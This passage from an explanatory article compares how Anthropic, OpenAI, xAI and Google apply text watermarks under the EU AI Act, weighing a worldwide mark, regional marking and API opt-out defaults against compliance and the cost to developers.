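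None of the four companies appears to have changed a default around 2 December, when the grace period ended. Anthropic had extended its watermark to older models during the autumn, and xAI had started watermarking in November. In his survey for the consultancy Timewell (2026), Hamamoto wrote on 6 November that OpenAI's EU watermark was still rolling out and that he couldn't confirm it was live. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced since then that the rollout is complete. If ChatGPT benefited from the grace period, its text for EU users has needed a mark since 2 December at the latest.

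### Marking everywhere, by region or with an opt-out

The best argument for marking text everywhere is that a company often can't know where people will read it. Claude may write a news summary for a request from a server in Virginia, and a publisher may then put that summary on a website in Vienna for Austrian readers. If Anthropic marked only text requested from Europe, it would leave this summary unmarked.

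The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka wondered why Anthropic didn't mark text only for EU users, since the watermark works during sampling and doesn't require a separate model. Someone replied that Anthropic offers Claude on the EU market and that Claude's output may be used there. This explains Anthropic's caution but doesn't prove that the Act requires a worldwide mark. OpenAI also sells in the EU and marks ChatGPT's text only there. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a "durable way" to limit the mark by region.

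OpenAI's policy fits that explanation better than it first seems to. OpenAI decides by region only for ChatGPT and Codex, where it deals directly with the user. For the API, where it can't tell who will eventually read the text, it leaves the decision to the customer.

Developers bear most of the burden of a worldwide mark. Anthropic watermarks the Denver marketing firm's newsletters, which the Act probably doesn't require, and the Leipzig grammar tool's output, despite the tool's exception. Neither developer can turn the mark off, even to test whether it harms their product. This policy is the easiest for regulators to check. If a long, unedited reply from a supported Claude model has no detectable mark, a regulator can ask Anthropic why without first finding out where the user was or what settings the customer chose.

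A regional limit makes more sense if the technology is still immature. OpenAI can learn how often its detector fails and how people misuse the results before it extends the watermark to users in countries that don't require it. But people in the EU also read text written elsewhere. If a tenant in London uses ChatGPT to write a letter to a Belgian landlord, the letter will carry no watermark. If only a fifth of the ChatGPT text that reaches EU readers was written in the EU, even a perfect detector would find the watermark in no more than a fifth of it. Regulators would also have to check how OpenAI decides who is in the EU, for example when someone in Ghent works through a company network in London.

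There is a good case for leaving the decision to API customers, because they know whether they are generating advertisements, correcting grammar or sending messages between machines, and OpenAI usually doesn't. But OpenAI's policy depends on customers knowing their duties and acting on them. Suppose 1,000 companies use an API to write text that needs a mark, and only one in twenty ever changes the default setting. Then 50 of them would publish marked text if the watermark were off by default, compared with 950 if it were on.

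OpenAI's default could also cause legal trouble for OpenAI itself. If the insurer used OpenAI's API for its letters and left the default setting unchanged, and OpenAI counted as the provider, OpenAI would be responsible for the unmarked letters.

xAI's default with an opt-out avoids much of this. A developer who has never heard of the AI Act gets marked text, and one with a real exception can still get unmarked text. It is probably the best fit with the Act of the three API policies, because the Act itself combines a general duty with exceptions. The main cost falls on regulators, who have to find out whether customers' reasons for opting out are true. Readers lose something too, since Grok's text may lack a mark because a customer opted out without a valid reason.

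The fit would be closer still if developers could switch the watermark off for a single request and give the reason. A publisher could then exempt its proofreading and keep the mark on its blurbs without using two models. But a programmer, rather than an administrator, would be making a legal decision many times a day, and a mistake in the code could leave thousands of texts unmarked.

The Commission planned to open two task forces for the Code's signatories in September, and The Next Web expected them to be the first place where companies compared their approaches. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can take part as signatories. xAI hasn't signed, so it presumably can't, although its API default may be the one most worth discussing.
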